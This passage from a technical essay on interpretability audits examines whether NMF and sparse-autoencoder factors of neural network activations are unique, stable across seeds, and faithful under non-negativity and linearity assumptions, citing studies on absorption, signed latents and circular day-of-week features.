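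Real activations may not meet these conditions. The condition on *H* requires every factor to be absent from some inputs. This is plausible for parts of an image, since many grid cells in the gymnast's photographs show the beam and none of her limbs. It fails for any factor that is always present, and the activations of language models often have a sizeable average component that every token shares. The condition on *W* requires every factor to be exactly zero on some units, which is demanding for patterns spread over hundreds of units. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes separability of both matrices as a strong assumption that most data sets don't satisfy, and looks for conditions under which at least some of the factors are unique. More data can help, because a larger sample is more likely to be scattered if the coefficients come from a suitable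 continuous distribution.

Checking the scattered condition is NP-hard, so in general no efficient method is known. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) checks it in reasonable time on synthetic data and hyperspectral images when the number of factors is not too large. An auditor with a small NMF dictionary could run the same check on the fitted matrices. If both matrices satisfy the condition, no other non-negative pair of that size has the same product *WH*. But NMF only approximates real activations, and a slightly different product with almost the same error could have quite different factors.

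### Conditions for sparse dictionaries

The theorems above assume no more factors than units. Larger dictionaries have to rely on sparsity. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a strong uniqueness result under three assumptions:

- Every activation is exactly a non-negative sum of at most *K* out of *M* directions.
- No combination of up to 2*K* of these directions comes close to cancelling out.
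- Every set of *K* features occurs together on some inputs, with enough variety in their strengths.

Any other exact dictionary that obeys the second assumption must then use more than *K* factors on some input. If it is also smaller than the true one, it must use at least 2*K* on some input. The theorem is about all possible inputs, and no sample comes close to covering them. With 4,096 features and 20 active at once, there are more than 10⁵³ possible sets of active features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a result for finite samples, but it requires sparse coefficients, nearly perpendicular features and at least as many samples as features.

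Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simplified SAE's latents can be wrong even when its factors are exactly right. The SAE has no bias or penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. In one example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two lie in opposite directions. The encoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. In another, three features at 120 degrees to one another have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

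Cui and colleagues prove that the true factors are the unique optimum only in the limit where the probability that any given feature is absent approaches one. They give no numerical threshold, but their argument relies on almost every input having at most one active feature. With 10,000 independent features, each absent 99.99 per cent of the time, about a quarter of inputs would have two or more active features. Judging by their latents, real SAEs are far from this limit. In the vision SAEs that Li (2026) trained for *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, between 76 and 552 latents are active on an average token.

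The two theories disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about how the coefficients are computed. Peng and colleagues allow any rule, while Cui and colleagues study a one-pass encoder, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section. A dictionary can therefore be unique in principle even when the SAE cannot find it. The SAE loss also has many local optima, and a training run may stop at any of them.

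### Refitting with another seed

Since none of these conditions can be confirmed for a large dictionary, the practical test is to fit it again and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for the initial weights.

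The order of the factors is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their factors first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each factor in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity. They did this once for the decoder directions (the factors themselves) and once for the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

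By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than those that keep only the *k* largest activations (TopK). Earlier studies of smaller, penalised SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of latents were shared.

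Unshared latents can still be interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicts its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responds to fragments of words, and the cosine between the two is about 0.1. Shared latents have better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't guarantee that another run will find the same latent.

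Instability also occurs outside language models. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs on each of several networks that solve differential equations and found a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched factors.

One explanation is that separate runs find the same subspace but different axes within it. This is the same freedom to choose *Q*, limited to part of the dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the unstable factors contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred. If so, an auditor could make claims about the subspace but not about the individual factors in it.

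### More data

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether more data would solve the problem. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The number of training steps stayed the same. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, but the factors were not. The results for Gemma-2-2B, using the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose, were:

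| Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings, TopK type | Shared at cosine 0.7, TopK type | Shared at cosine 0.7, ReLU type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The threshold matters because two matchings can agree on a partner that has little to do with the original latent, as the gap between the second and third columns shows. In one such pair, with a mean cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent responds to medical words, especially words about cancer, and the second responds to mathematical expressions and code.

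These figures may even be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so the runs probably started from the same weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries from smaller and larger samples must converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes identifiability and successful optimisation. More data removes sampling error but doesn't help researchers choose between dictionaries that fit the whole population equally well.

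### Width, splitting and absorption

The factors also depend on the dictionary's width. The best-known case is feature splitting, where a larger SAE has several latents in place of one in a smaller SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others could replace latents in the smaller SAE that behaved similarly. The researchers also trained SAEs on the factors of another SAE and found that many of these factors break down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, which suggests that the factors of large dictionaries are not elementary.

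Peng and colleagues argue that an SAE of limited size should recover the most common features first and keep them as it grows, so wider dictionaries should not only become more fragmented. They tested this on two text-embedding models, with SAEs ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the features in the SAE with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one. For hierarchies such as places and species, the two largest SAEs best recovered both broad and narrow features, and some broad features that had disappeared at medium widths came back.

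This is good evidence that part of a dictionary doesn't depend on its width, but we can conclude less about the rest. The stable part is about 4,000 features, only 3 per cent of the largest dictionary, and the theory predicts that they are the most common ones. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour will more often be working with the other 97 per cent.

Absorption is harder to detect because the SAE objective rewards it. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "is the word lion" along perpendicular unit vectors *u* and *v*. The activation for "lamp" is *u*, and the activation for "lion" is *u* + *v*. A dictionary with the factors *u* and *v* needs two coefficients of 1 for "lion", which sum to 2. A dictionary with *u* and (*u* + *v*)/√2 needs only one coefficient, of about 1.41. Both reconstruct every word perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

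The "starts with L" latent then does not activate on "lion", although the model does represent that the word starts with L. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when a narrow feature occurs only together with a broad one, the narrow latent can take over any share of the broad feature while reconstruction stays perfect, and the sparsity loss falls as that share grows.

In the two-by-two example, the input (0, 3) showed the second part on its own. The corresponding input here would be a "lion" that does not start with L, which no text will contain. Refitting may not reveal the error either, because the fitting objective favors absorption in every run.

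### Does stability imply correctness?

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed to make SAEs stable by restricting where the factors can lie. Each factor must be a weighted average of real activations, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres computed from them. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. They trained each method four times on the vision model DINOv2 and measured stability as the mean cosine between matched factors:

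| Method | Stability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| SAE with sparsity penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The archetypal SAE appears to combine the stability of the older methods with the fit of a TopK SAE. (Convex NMF is a variant of semi-NMF whose factors are also built from data points.)

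Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute most of this stability to initialization. The archetypal dictionary starts at the cluster centres, which are the same in every run, so the distance between two dictionaries is zero before training, whereas TopK dictionaries start from different random weights. In the method's public example code, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same fixed start. The distance between its runs, defined as one minus the mean matched cosine, fell from 0.433 to 0.068 on image data, below the archetypal SAE's 0.243. On Pythia-160M it fell from 0.200 to 0.112, compared with 0.170 for the archetypal SAE.

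They then gave the archetypal SAE random starts too. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest factor in the other run had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence. Paulo and Belrose suspect a similar flaw in an earlier study that matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because all the SAEs in that study had the same random seed.

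Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem, which is that unrelated factors can have a high cosine. If all activations share a large average component, factors that lie close to the data will point in roughly the same direction, whatever they represent. The mean cosine between different cluster centres was 0.362 for Pythia and 0.298 for DINOv2, and subtracting the average activation reduced both to almost zero. The archetypal paper reports standardising the data, which would have removed the average component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

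These tests cover one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of a small language model, without a search over settings, so the constraint may still help elsewhere. They also don't address other evidence for archetypal SAEs that is more directly relevant to whether the factors are correct than the stability score is. In a ResNet classifier, with 32,000 factors, the average cosine between a class's output direction and the nearest factor was 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.31 for a TopK SAE. Archetypal SAEs were also better at separating known objects in synthetic collages.

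Factors can be stable across independent starting points and still be wrong. In the four-input example, PCA returns the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to length, every time, but neither is one of the pure parts. A method can also be stable because its constraints leave it little freedom, which may be why semi-NMF and convex NMF score so well here despite their poor fit. Instability is more informative, because if a factor disappears when only the seed changes, the data and the method together did not determine it, so the auditor has no grounds for singling it out as the model's own.

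### How close a match has to be

A cosine of 0.7 is a common threshold, but it is too lenient if the auditor wants two factors to be interchangeable. Li compared what matched factors contribute to the activations. Let *c* be the cosine between the two directions, ρ the cosine between their coefficients across all tokens, and *r* the ratio of the overall sizes of those coefficients. The squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

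$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

For a given *c* and ρ, this difference is smallest when *r* = *c*ρ, where it equals 1 − (*c*ρ)². With *c* = 0.7, it is therefore at least 51 per cent, even if both latents are active on exactly the same tokens.

Li also removed a factor from the running model, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the effects on the output. The removals counted as equivalent if the squared difference between their effects was at most a quarter of the first effect's squared size. Across three settings on DINOv2 and another vision model, SigLIP, with five SAEs and 2,560 pairs in each setting, between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed. When Li shuffled the matches among trained factors, no pairs passed. A rule based on directions alone mispredicted the outcome for at most 3.4 per cent of pairs, but its threshold for the decoder cosine was 0.96. The formula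 above, with a cut-off of 0.25, was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent and doesn't require running the later layers.

### A refitting procedure

An auditor can put these findings into practice as follows.

1. Fit the dictionary several times, changing the initial weights and the order of the data. In some runs, change the sample of inputs as well. Confirm that the dictionaries differ before training starts.
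2. Subtract the average activation before fitting a method that allows negative entries. NMF needs the original non-negative data, so compare its factors with the cosine between unrelated factors as a baseline.
3. Match the factors one to one with the Hungarian algorithm. If the dictionary is too large for that, pair each factor with its nearest neighbour instead. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that the two rules select almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.
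4. Fix the threshold in advance and apply it to the coefficients as well as the directions. The 0.7 rule allows comparison with published figures, and Li's formula tests whether two factors do the same work in the layer.
5. Repeat the comparison at neighbouring ranks, or at half and double the width.
6. Report the share of factors that recur in every refit, and state separately how often each factor named in the audit's findings recurs.

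The last figure matters most for any particular claim. A dictionary can support a finding only if the factors the finding rests on recur, whether 30 or 90 per cent of all its factors do. If a factor does not recur but its subspace does, the auditor can restate the finding for the subspace. If neither recurs, the factor is at most a lead for further tests.

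## Testing the non-negativity assumption

Refitting cannot reveal errors caused by the constraints, because a pattern created by a constraint will recur in every fit. NMF assumes that the data, the factors and the coefficients are all non-negative, and an audit should treat these three assumptions separately. An auditor can check the first by looking at the activations. The other two restrict how the activations can be explained, and they can be wrong even when every activation is positive.

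### Data, factors and coefficients

A rectifier such as ReLU makes activations non-negative, but the network did not necessarily build them by adding non-negative patterns. A ReLU unit adds its inputs with weights of either sign and replaces a negative total with zero, so a feature can lower the unit's activation as well as raise it.

In the residual stream, even the data include both positive and negative values. Ecco sets the negative values to zero, which makes NMF possible but discards any information they carried.

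The table shows where each assumption applies.

| Method and place | Data | Factors | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF after a rectifier | non-negative | non-negative | non-negative |
| Semi-NMF on the residual stream | either sign | either sign | non-negative |
| Ordinary SAE on the residual stream | either sign | either sign | non-negative |
| Sparse coding with signed coefficients | either sign | either sign | either sign |

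If coefficients can't be negative, a factor can't be subtracted, so a scale with two ends, such as hot and cold, needs a separate factor for each end. If the factors also have no negative entries, no factor can lower a unit's activation. NMF imposes both constraints, while semi-NMF and ordinary SAEs constrain only the coefficients.

### How NMF misreads subtraction

Suppose that a feature A makes two neurons fire at (1, 1), and that a feature B lowers the first neuron, so that inputs with both features give (0.4, 1). The network has computed

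$$(0.4,\,1)=(1,\,1)+(-0.6,\,0).$$

NMF can't use the pattern (−0.6, 0). It can still reproduce both activations exactly with two factors, in several ways:

$$\begin{aligned}(0.4,\,1)&=0.4\,(1,\,0)+1\,(0,\,1)\\ (0.4,\,1)&=0.4\,(1,\,1)+0.6\,(0,\,1)\\ (0.4,\,1)&=1\,(0.4,\,1).\end{aligned}$$

With the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1), B appears only as a weaker coefficient on the first neuron's part. With (1, 1) and (0, 1), feature A seems to have dropped to 40 per cent, and a new part appears on the second neuron, where B changed nothing. With (1, 1) and (0.4, 1), the combination of A and B gets its own template. None of the three factor pairs shows that the network subtracts B.

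This could mislead someone auditing a credit model. Let A be a steady income and B a postcode that counts against the applicant. Using the first decomposition, the auditor would report weaker evidence of income for some applicants, and the postcode would not appear as a factor.

The rectifier removes even more information when B occurs alone. The two neurons then receive (−0.6, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), the same activation as for an input with neither feature. No decomposition of the rectified activations can distinguish the two cases. An auditor who suspects suppression should therefore collect the activations before ReLU and fit semi-NMF, which can represent B as the factor (−0.6, 0) with a positive coefficient. Comparing pairs of inputs that differ only in B also helps. If adding B consistently lowers the activations of some units, an account that only adds non-negative parts is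 wrong for that feature.

### Non-negative rank

The sign constraints also affect how many factors a layer seems to need. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the smallest number of factors that reproduce it exactly when both factors and coefficients can have any sign. The non-negative rank is the smallest number when neither can be negative. It is never lower than the ordinary rank, and it can be higher. The standard example has four units as rows and four inputs as columns:

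$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank 3 because its fourth row equals the second plus the third minus the first. NMF needs four factors because it can't use subtraction in this way. The matrix has ones in row 1, column 1; row 2, column 3; row 3, column 2; and row 4, column 4. If a single factor contributed to two of these ones, such as the first two, it would be active in units 1 and 2 and on inputs 1 and 3, so it would also add something to row 1, column 3. That entry is zero, and no other factor can cancel the addition. Every other pair leads to the same conflict, so each of the four ones needs its own factor.

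The matrix has a simple structure that the four factors obscure. Units 1 and 4 are always opposite, and so are units 2 and 3. With *s* and *t* each equal to 1 or −1, every column has the form

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)+\tfrac{s}{2}(1,0,0,-1)+\tfrac{t}{2}(0,1,-1,0).$$

The layer stores two variables, each with two ends, plus a constant. This takes three dimensions, but NMF needs four factors. One exact solution has a factor for each end of each variable, and another has a factor for each input. An auditor who counts factors therefore gets neither the number of dimensions in the layer nor the number of variables.

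Semi-NMF needs only three factors, for example (2, 0, 1, −1), (0, 2, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first input is half the first factor plus half the second. But none of these factors corresponds to *s* or *t*, so relaxing the non-negativity constraint reduces the number of factors to the matrix's rank without revealing the two variables.

### Non-negative rank as a measure of memorisation

Finding the non-negative rank of a large matrix is NP-hard, and noise would raise it anyway. Non-negative rank can still be useful for comparing networks. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018) used it to detect whether a classifier has memorised its training examples.

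Their argument starts from the fact that a ReLU layer acts as a linear map on any single input, because each unit is either on or off. If every input in a batch activates the same units, the layer is linear for the whole batch. If the inputs activate different units, the pattern can be reproduced with a set of switches, each of which turns on one group of units for one group of inputs. An exact NMF provides such a set, with one switch per factor, so the minimum number of switches is at most the non-negative rank.

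Collins and colleagues expected the deep layers of a network that generalises well to treat images of one class alike, and so to need fewer factors than those of a network that has memorised its examples. To test this, they took batches of images from a single class, replaced a layer's activations with their NMF reconstruction from *k* factors, and ran the rest of the network. They repeated this for many values of *k* and used the area under the curve of accuracy against *k* as the score. A large area means a few factors are enough to preserve the predictions.

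They forced networks to memorise by randomising a share of the training labels. They trained 60 networks with 11 layers on the CIFAR-10 image set, ten at each of six levels of randomisation, and all reached perfect accuracy on the training data. In the deep layers, networks with more random labels lost accuracy sooner under NMF compression. The early layers behaved alike in all networks except those with entirely random labels, where the whole process seemed to start earlier. PCA separated the levels of randomisation less clearly than NMF, because it preserved accuracy with few components even in networks that had memorised a lot. Switching off random units also separated the levels less clearly than NMF.

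The measure also worked without artificial noise. Across 96 networks trained on the correct labels with different settings, the area correlated at −0.82 with the generalisation error, compared with −0.61 for random switching. (The paper ranks PCA second but gives its correlation as −.064, probably a misprint for −0.64.) In three further training runs, the area peaked at almost the same time as the test error reached its minimum, so it could indicate when to stop training. Across 50 ImageNet classes, the area for each class correlated at 0.78 with VGG-19's accuracy on that class. Collins's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2019), adds an upper bound on memorisation in terms of non-negative rank.

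These results are good evidence that the sign constraint captures something about ReLU networks that PCA misses. But the number of factors is not a count of concepts, or even a direct measure of nonlinearity. Every unit is on for the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) from the previous section, so the layer applies the same linear map to both inputs, yet NMF needs two factors. A high non-negative rank can therefore reflect ordinary variation within a batch. The score is best used to compare networks of the same design on the same images.

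### The case against non-negative coefficients

Requiring non-negative coefficients is a separate issue that also matters for semi-NMF and SAEs. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that many concepts have two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and that ordinary SAEs split each into two latents or lose one end.

Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to the encoder. They show that the encoders of three common SAEs (ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU) are each the first step of an iterative sparse-coding solver, with a different sparsity penalty for each. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. All three penalties include a constraint that coefficients be non-negative, which sparsity does not require. Removing this constraint from TopK gives AbsTopK, which keeps the *k* values largest in magnitude, with their signs. For the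 values (0.9, −0.8, 0.3) and *k* = 2, TopK returns (0.9, 0, 0.3), while AbsTopK returns (0.9, −0.8, 0).

As an illustration, they wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "man" or "woman". One AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They also trained all three types of sparse SAE (TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK) on two layers of each of four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error in most settings. Across six benchmark tasks and all eight layers, it scored highest in 40 of 48 comparisons and tied for first in one. It led most consistently at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession, where it came first in all eight layers. Many of the other margins were only 0.01 or 0.02, and the table of scores has no error bars.

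Zhu and colleagues also used the latents to make models safer. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, from 77.3 to 75.9. TopK scored 78.2 on HarmBench and 75.2 on MMLU, and the supervised difference-in-means method scored 80.6 and 75.8. On Gemma2-2B, difference-in-means scored slightly higher than AbsTopK on HarmBench and slightly lower on MMLU.

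All the SAEs had the same number of latents, but AbsTopK had twice as many directions available because a signed latent can point in two directions. Some of its advantage may come from this extra capacity rather than from concepts that have two opposite ends.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving the signed SAE half the width. The signed SAE's latents are zero within a learned interval, positive above it and negative below it. The non-negative baseline was a Gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from its magnitude, avoiding the shrinkage that a sparsity penalty causes.

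The argument about splitting held on synthetic data built from signed axes. The table gives the average error in the scale of the recovered coefficients, where 0 is perfect.

| SAE | Latents | Error, positive side | Error, negative side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, non-negative | 128 | 0.440 | 1.051 |
| Gated, non-negative | 256 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Sign-aware gated | 128 | 0.039 | 0.055 |

The non-negative SAE needed twice as many latents to match the sign-aware SAE. Wieciech and colleagues then trained both types on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 latents active per token, the sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents reconstructed the activations about as well as the non-negative one with 32,768. Its explained variance ranged from 0.8 percentage points lower to 2.2 points higher, and its share of latents that were never active was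 35 to 82 points lower.

Signed coefficients therefore save space, but this does not show that the positive and negative sides of a latent belong together. In a toy test with 16 pairs of opposite features in a plane, the sign-aware SAE represented fewer than 5 per cent of the pairs cleanly with a single latent once two pairs were active on the same input.

### The case for non-negative coefficients

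A network can benefit from putting unrelated features at opposite ends of one axis, as Elhage's toy networks did when they stored four features as two opposite pairs.

Take again the example of Shi and colleagues in which two features share the single number *a* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, and let *f*₁ be "this text is in French" and *f*₂ "this text is Python code". Each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. A rectified readout, which takes the positive part of *a* as French and the negative part as code, fails only when both are present, with probability *p*². Dividing this error by the variance of a feature, *p*(1 − *p*), gives the share of variance recovered:

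$$R^2=1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)}=1-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This gives the earlier figure of about 95 per cent for *p* = 0.05. A linear readout is limited to 50 per cent because the variance of *a* is twice that of either feature, so the squared correlation between a feature and *a* is exactly one half. If the two features never occur together, the rectified readout is perfect, but the linear limit at *p* = 0.05 rises only to 53 per cent.

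Shi and colleagues also compare this arrangement with storing French alone and always answering "no" for code. The total expected error is 2*p*² for the shared axis and *p* for the dedicated one, so sharing gives a network with limited space a lower expected error whenever *p* is below one half.

A non-negative dictionary can represent the two features separately, with one factor along the axis and another in the opposite direction. A signed dictionary needs only one factor, whose coefficient is *f*₁ − *f*₂. An auditor would see a scale running from Python to French and might look for a concept that explains it, although the model represents no such concept.

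A signed SAE can merge two features without increasing the reconstruction error when the network has stored them in exactly opposite directions, whether or not they are related. Wieciech and colleagues calculated the error from merging two equally common features that never occur together, with directions of length one and a cosine *c* of zero or less between them. The best single direction loses a share (1 + *c*)/2 of their squared length, which is half for perpendicular directions and zero for exactly opposite ones.

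Non-negativity also removes interference between features that are not exactly opposite. If three features lie at 120 degrees to one another and only the first is active, at strength 1, the inner products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A rectifier sets the negative values to zero and recovers the input exactly. AbsTopK with *k* = 2 and the same encoder would keep one of the −½ values, assigning a negative activation to a feature that is absent.

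### Telling one concept from two features

An auditor can't tell which case applies from the directions alone, since hot and cold may lie in opposite directions, and so may French and Python. The auditor has to examine what activates each side and how the later layers respond.

Wieciech and colleagues directly tested how the meanings of a latent's two sides relate. They sampled 150 sign-aware latents that were active on both sides and collected passages for each side. Two language models, not told which side was positive, then described each side and judged how the two were related. The models agreed on 135 latents, of which only 2 (1.5 per cent) showed a coherent opposition. They judged the two sides to be unrelated features in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for random pairings of sides from different latents, 59 per cent for AbsTopK latents, and 63 per cent for nearly opposite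 pairs of latents from the non-negative SAE. One of the rare coherent oppositions was between concrete, countable nouns and abstract plurals.

The judges agreed only moderately, and they recognised a relation in only 75 per cent of cases when both sets of passages came from the same side of a latent. Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable for just 36 per cent of the latents. The test may therefore have missed some subtle oppositions. But because its results matched those for random pairings, an auditor should not assume that a signed latent represents one concept.

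An intervention test on the same population gave a different result. Wieciech and colleagues pushed each latent to a high positive value and then to a high negative value in the running model, and compared the changes in the log-probabilities of all next tokens. Their score is the correlation between the two sets of changes with its sign reversed, so 1 means the two pushes have exactly opposite effects. Signed latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49 because pushing either way disturbed the model similarly. Nearly opposite pairs of non-negative latents scored between −0.38 and −0.71.

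The high scores show that pushing a signed latent up and down can have opposite effects, but two separate features can also produce such scores. The tests started from passages where the latent was already active. Suppose the latent's positive side represents French and its negative side Python, and later layers read the two sides through separate rectifiers, each affecting its own small group of words. If French starts at strength 1, pushing the latent up to 2 raises the French words, while pushing it down to −1 removes the French and raises the Python words. These two changes have a correlation of about −0.71, so the score is 0.71 even though French and Python share no concept. The stronger French is at the start, the closer the score comes to 1.

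The test would separate the two cases better if it started from neutral passages, where the coefficient is zero. If the later layers use the two halves of the axis as separate features, an upward push would affect only French words and a downward push only Python words, giving a score near zero. If they use the axis as a single scale, the same words would rise with one push and fall with the other, and the score would stay near 1.

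The auditor can also write inputs to test the axis. For a scale such as hot to cold, a graded series of texts from "boiling" through "lukewarm" to "freezing" should move the coefficient steadily from one side to the other. French and Python are not ends of a scale, but they can occur together, as in a French comment inside a Python program. If the coefficient is strong, with opposite signs, for French prose and English-language code but close to zero on the comment's tokens, the two features are probably cancelling, and the auditor should report them separately.

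## Testing the linearity assumption

Some variables do not fit on a single axis. The hour of the day returns to its starting point every 24 hours, and a colour has both a hue and a lightness. If a model stores such a variable along a curve, a linear decomposition can still fit well, because sums of linear factors can approximate the curve. The auditor may then report one variable as several separate concepts.

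The linear representation hypothesis can fail in two ways. A feature may need more than one direction, or the length along a direction may mean something other than the feature's strength. Researchers have found examples of both, and a linear decomposition can still fit well in either case.

### Fitting a circle with straight factors

Suppose a layer stores the time of day as an angle θ, using the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Take three factors of length one, 120 degrees apart:

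$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Every point on the circle lies on a factor or between two neighbouring ones. If θ is between 0 and 120 degrees, then

$$(\cos\theta,\,\sin\theta)=\frac{\sin(120^\circ-\theta)}{\sin120^\circ}\,w_1+\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin120^\circ}\,w_2 ,$$

and the other two arcs work in the same way. The coefficients are never negative, at most two factors are active, and the reconstruction is exact. On a 24-hour clock the factors would stand for midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and 4 a.m. would be midnight plus 8 a.m. An auditor would see a perfect fit, a sparse code and three concepts, with no sign that the layer stores a single angle.

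Turning all three factors by the same angle gives another perfect dictionary. After a turn of 60 degrees, no new factor has a cosine above 0.5 with any old one, so a comparison at the usual threshold of 0.7 would find no shared factors. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this is one reason why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree. (A manifold, in this literature, is a curve or curved surface on which the activations for a concept appear to lie.)

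Under a sparsity penalty, an SAE with spare latents can lower its loss by dividing the circle more finely, so that each latent covers a short arc. With three evenly spaced factors, the coefficients for a point halfway between two neighbours sum to 2, but with seven they sum to only 1.11.

The fit stays good even if only one factor may be active at a time. The best coefficient for a point at an angle φ from its nearest factor is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. With seven factors φ is at most 25.7 degrees, so the worst error is about 19 per cent of the point's squared length. The average over the circle is

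$$\frac{7}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/7}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac12-\frac{7}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{7}\approx 0.064 ,$$

or about 6 per cent. An explained variance of 94 per cent would pass for a very good result with a real network. With twenty factors the average error falls below 1 per cent.

Causal tests on single factors can also mislead. For example, 4 a.m. is *w*₁ + *w*₂, and doubling the first coefficient gives a point in the direction of 2 a.m. that lies 1.73 units from the centre instead of 1. The edit changes the time, but it also moves the activation off the circle, to a point that ordinary inputs may never produce. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this helps explain why steering with individual SAE factors is often ineffective or brittle.

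### Days of the week

The most closely studied circular feature in language models represents the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A location feature might split into independent parts for latitude and longitude, and a dog-breed feature might split into breeds that are never active together.

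Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's factors by high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the result with PCA. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. Days and months also did so in Mistral 7B. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 using their statistical measures of irreducibility, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th.

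They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, about what guessing among seven days would give, so it does not successfully use the circle for this task.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues located the circle with a linear probe, moved the activation to the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points at many angles and distances from the centre, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

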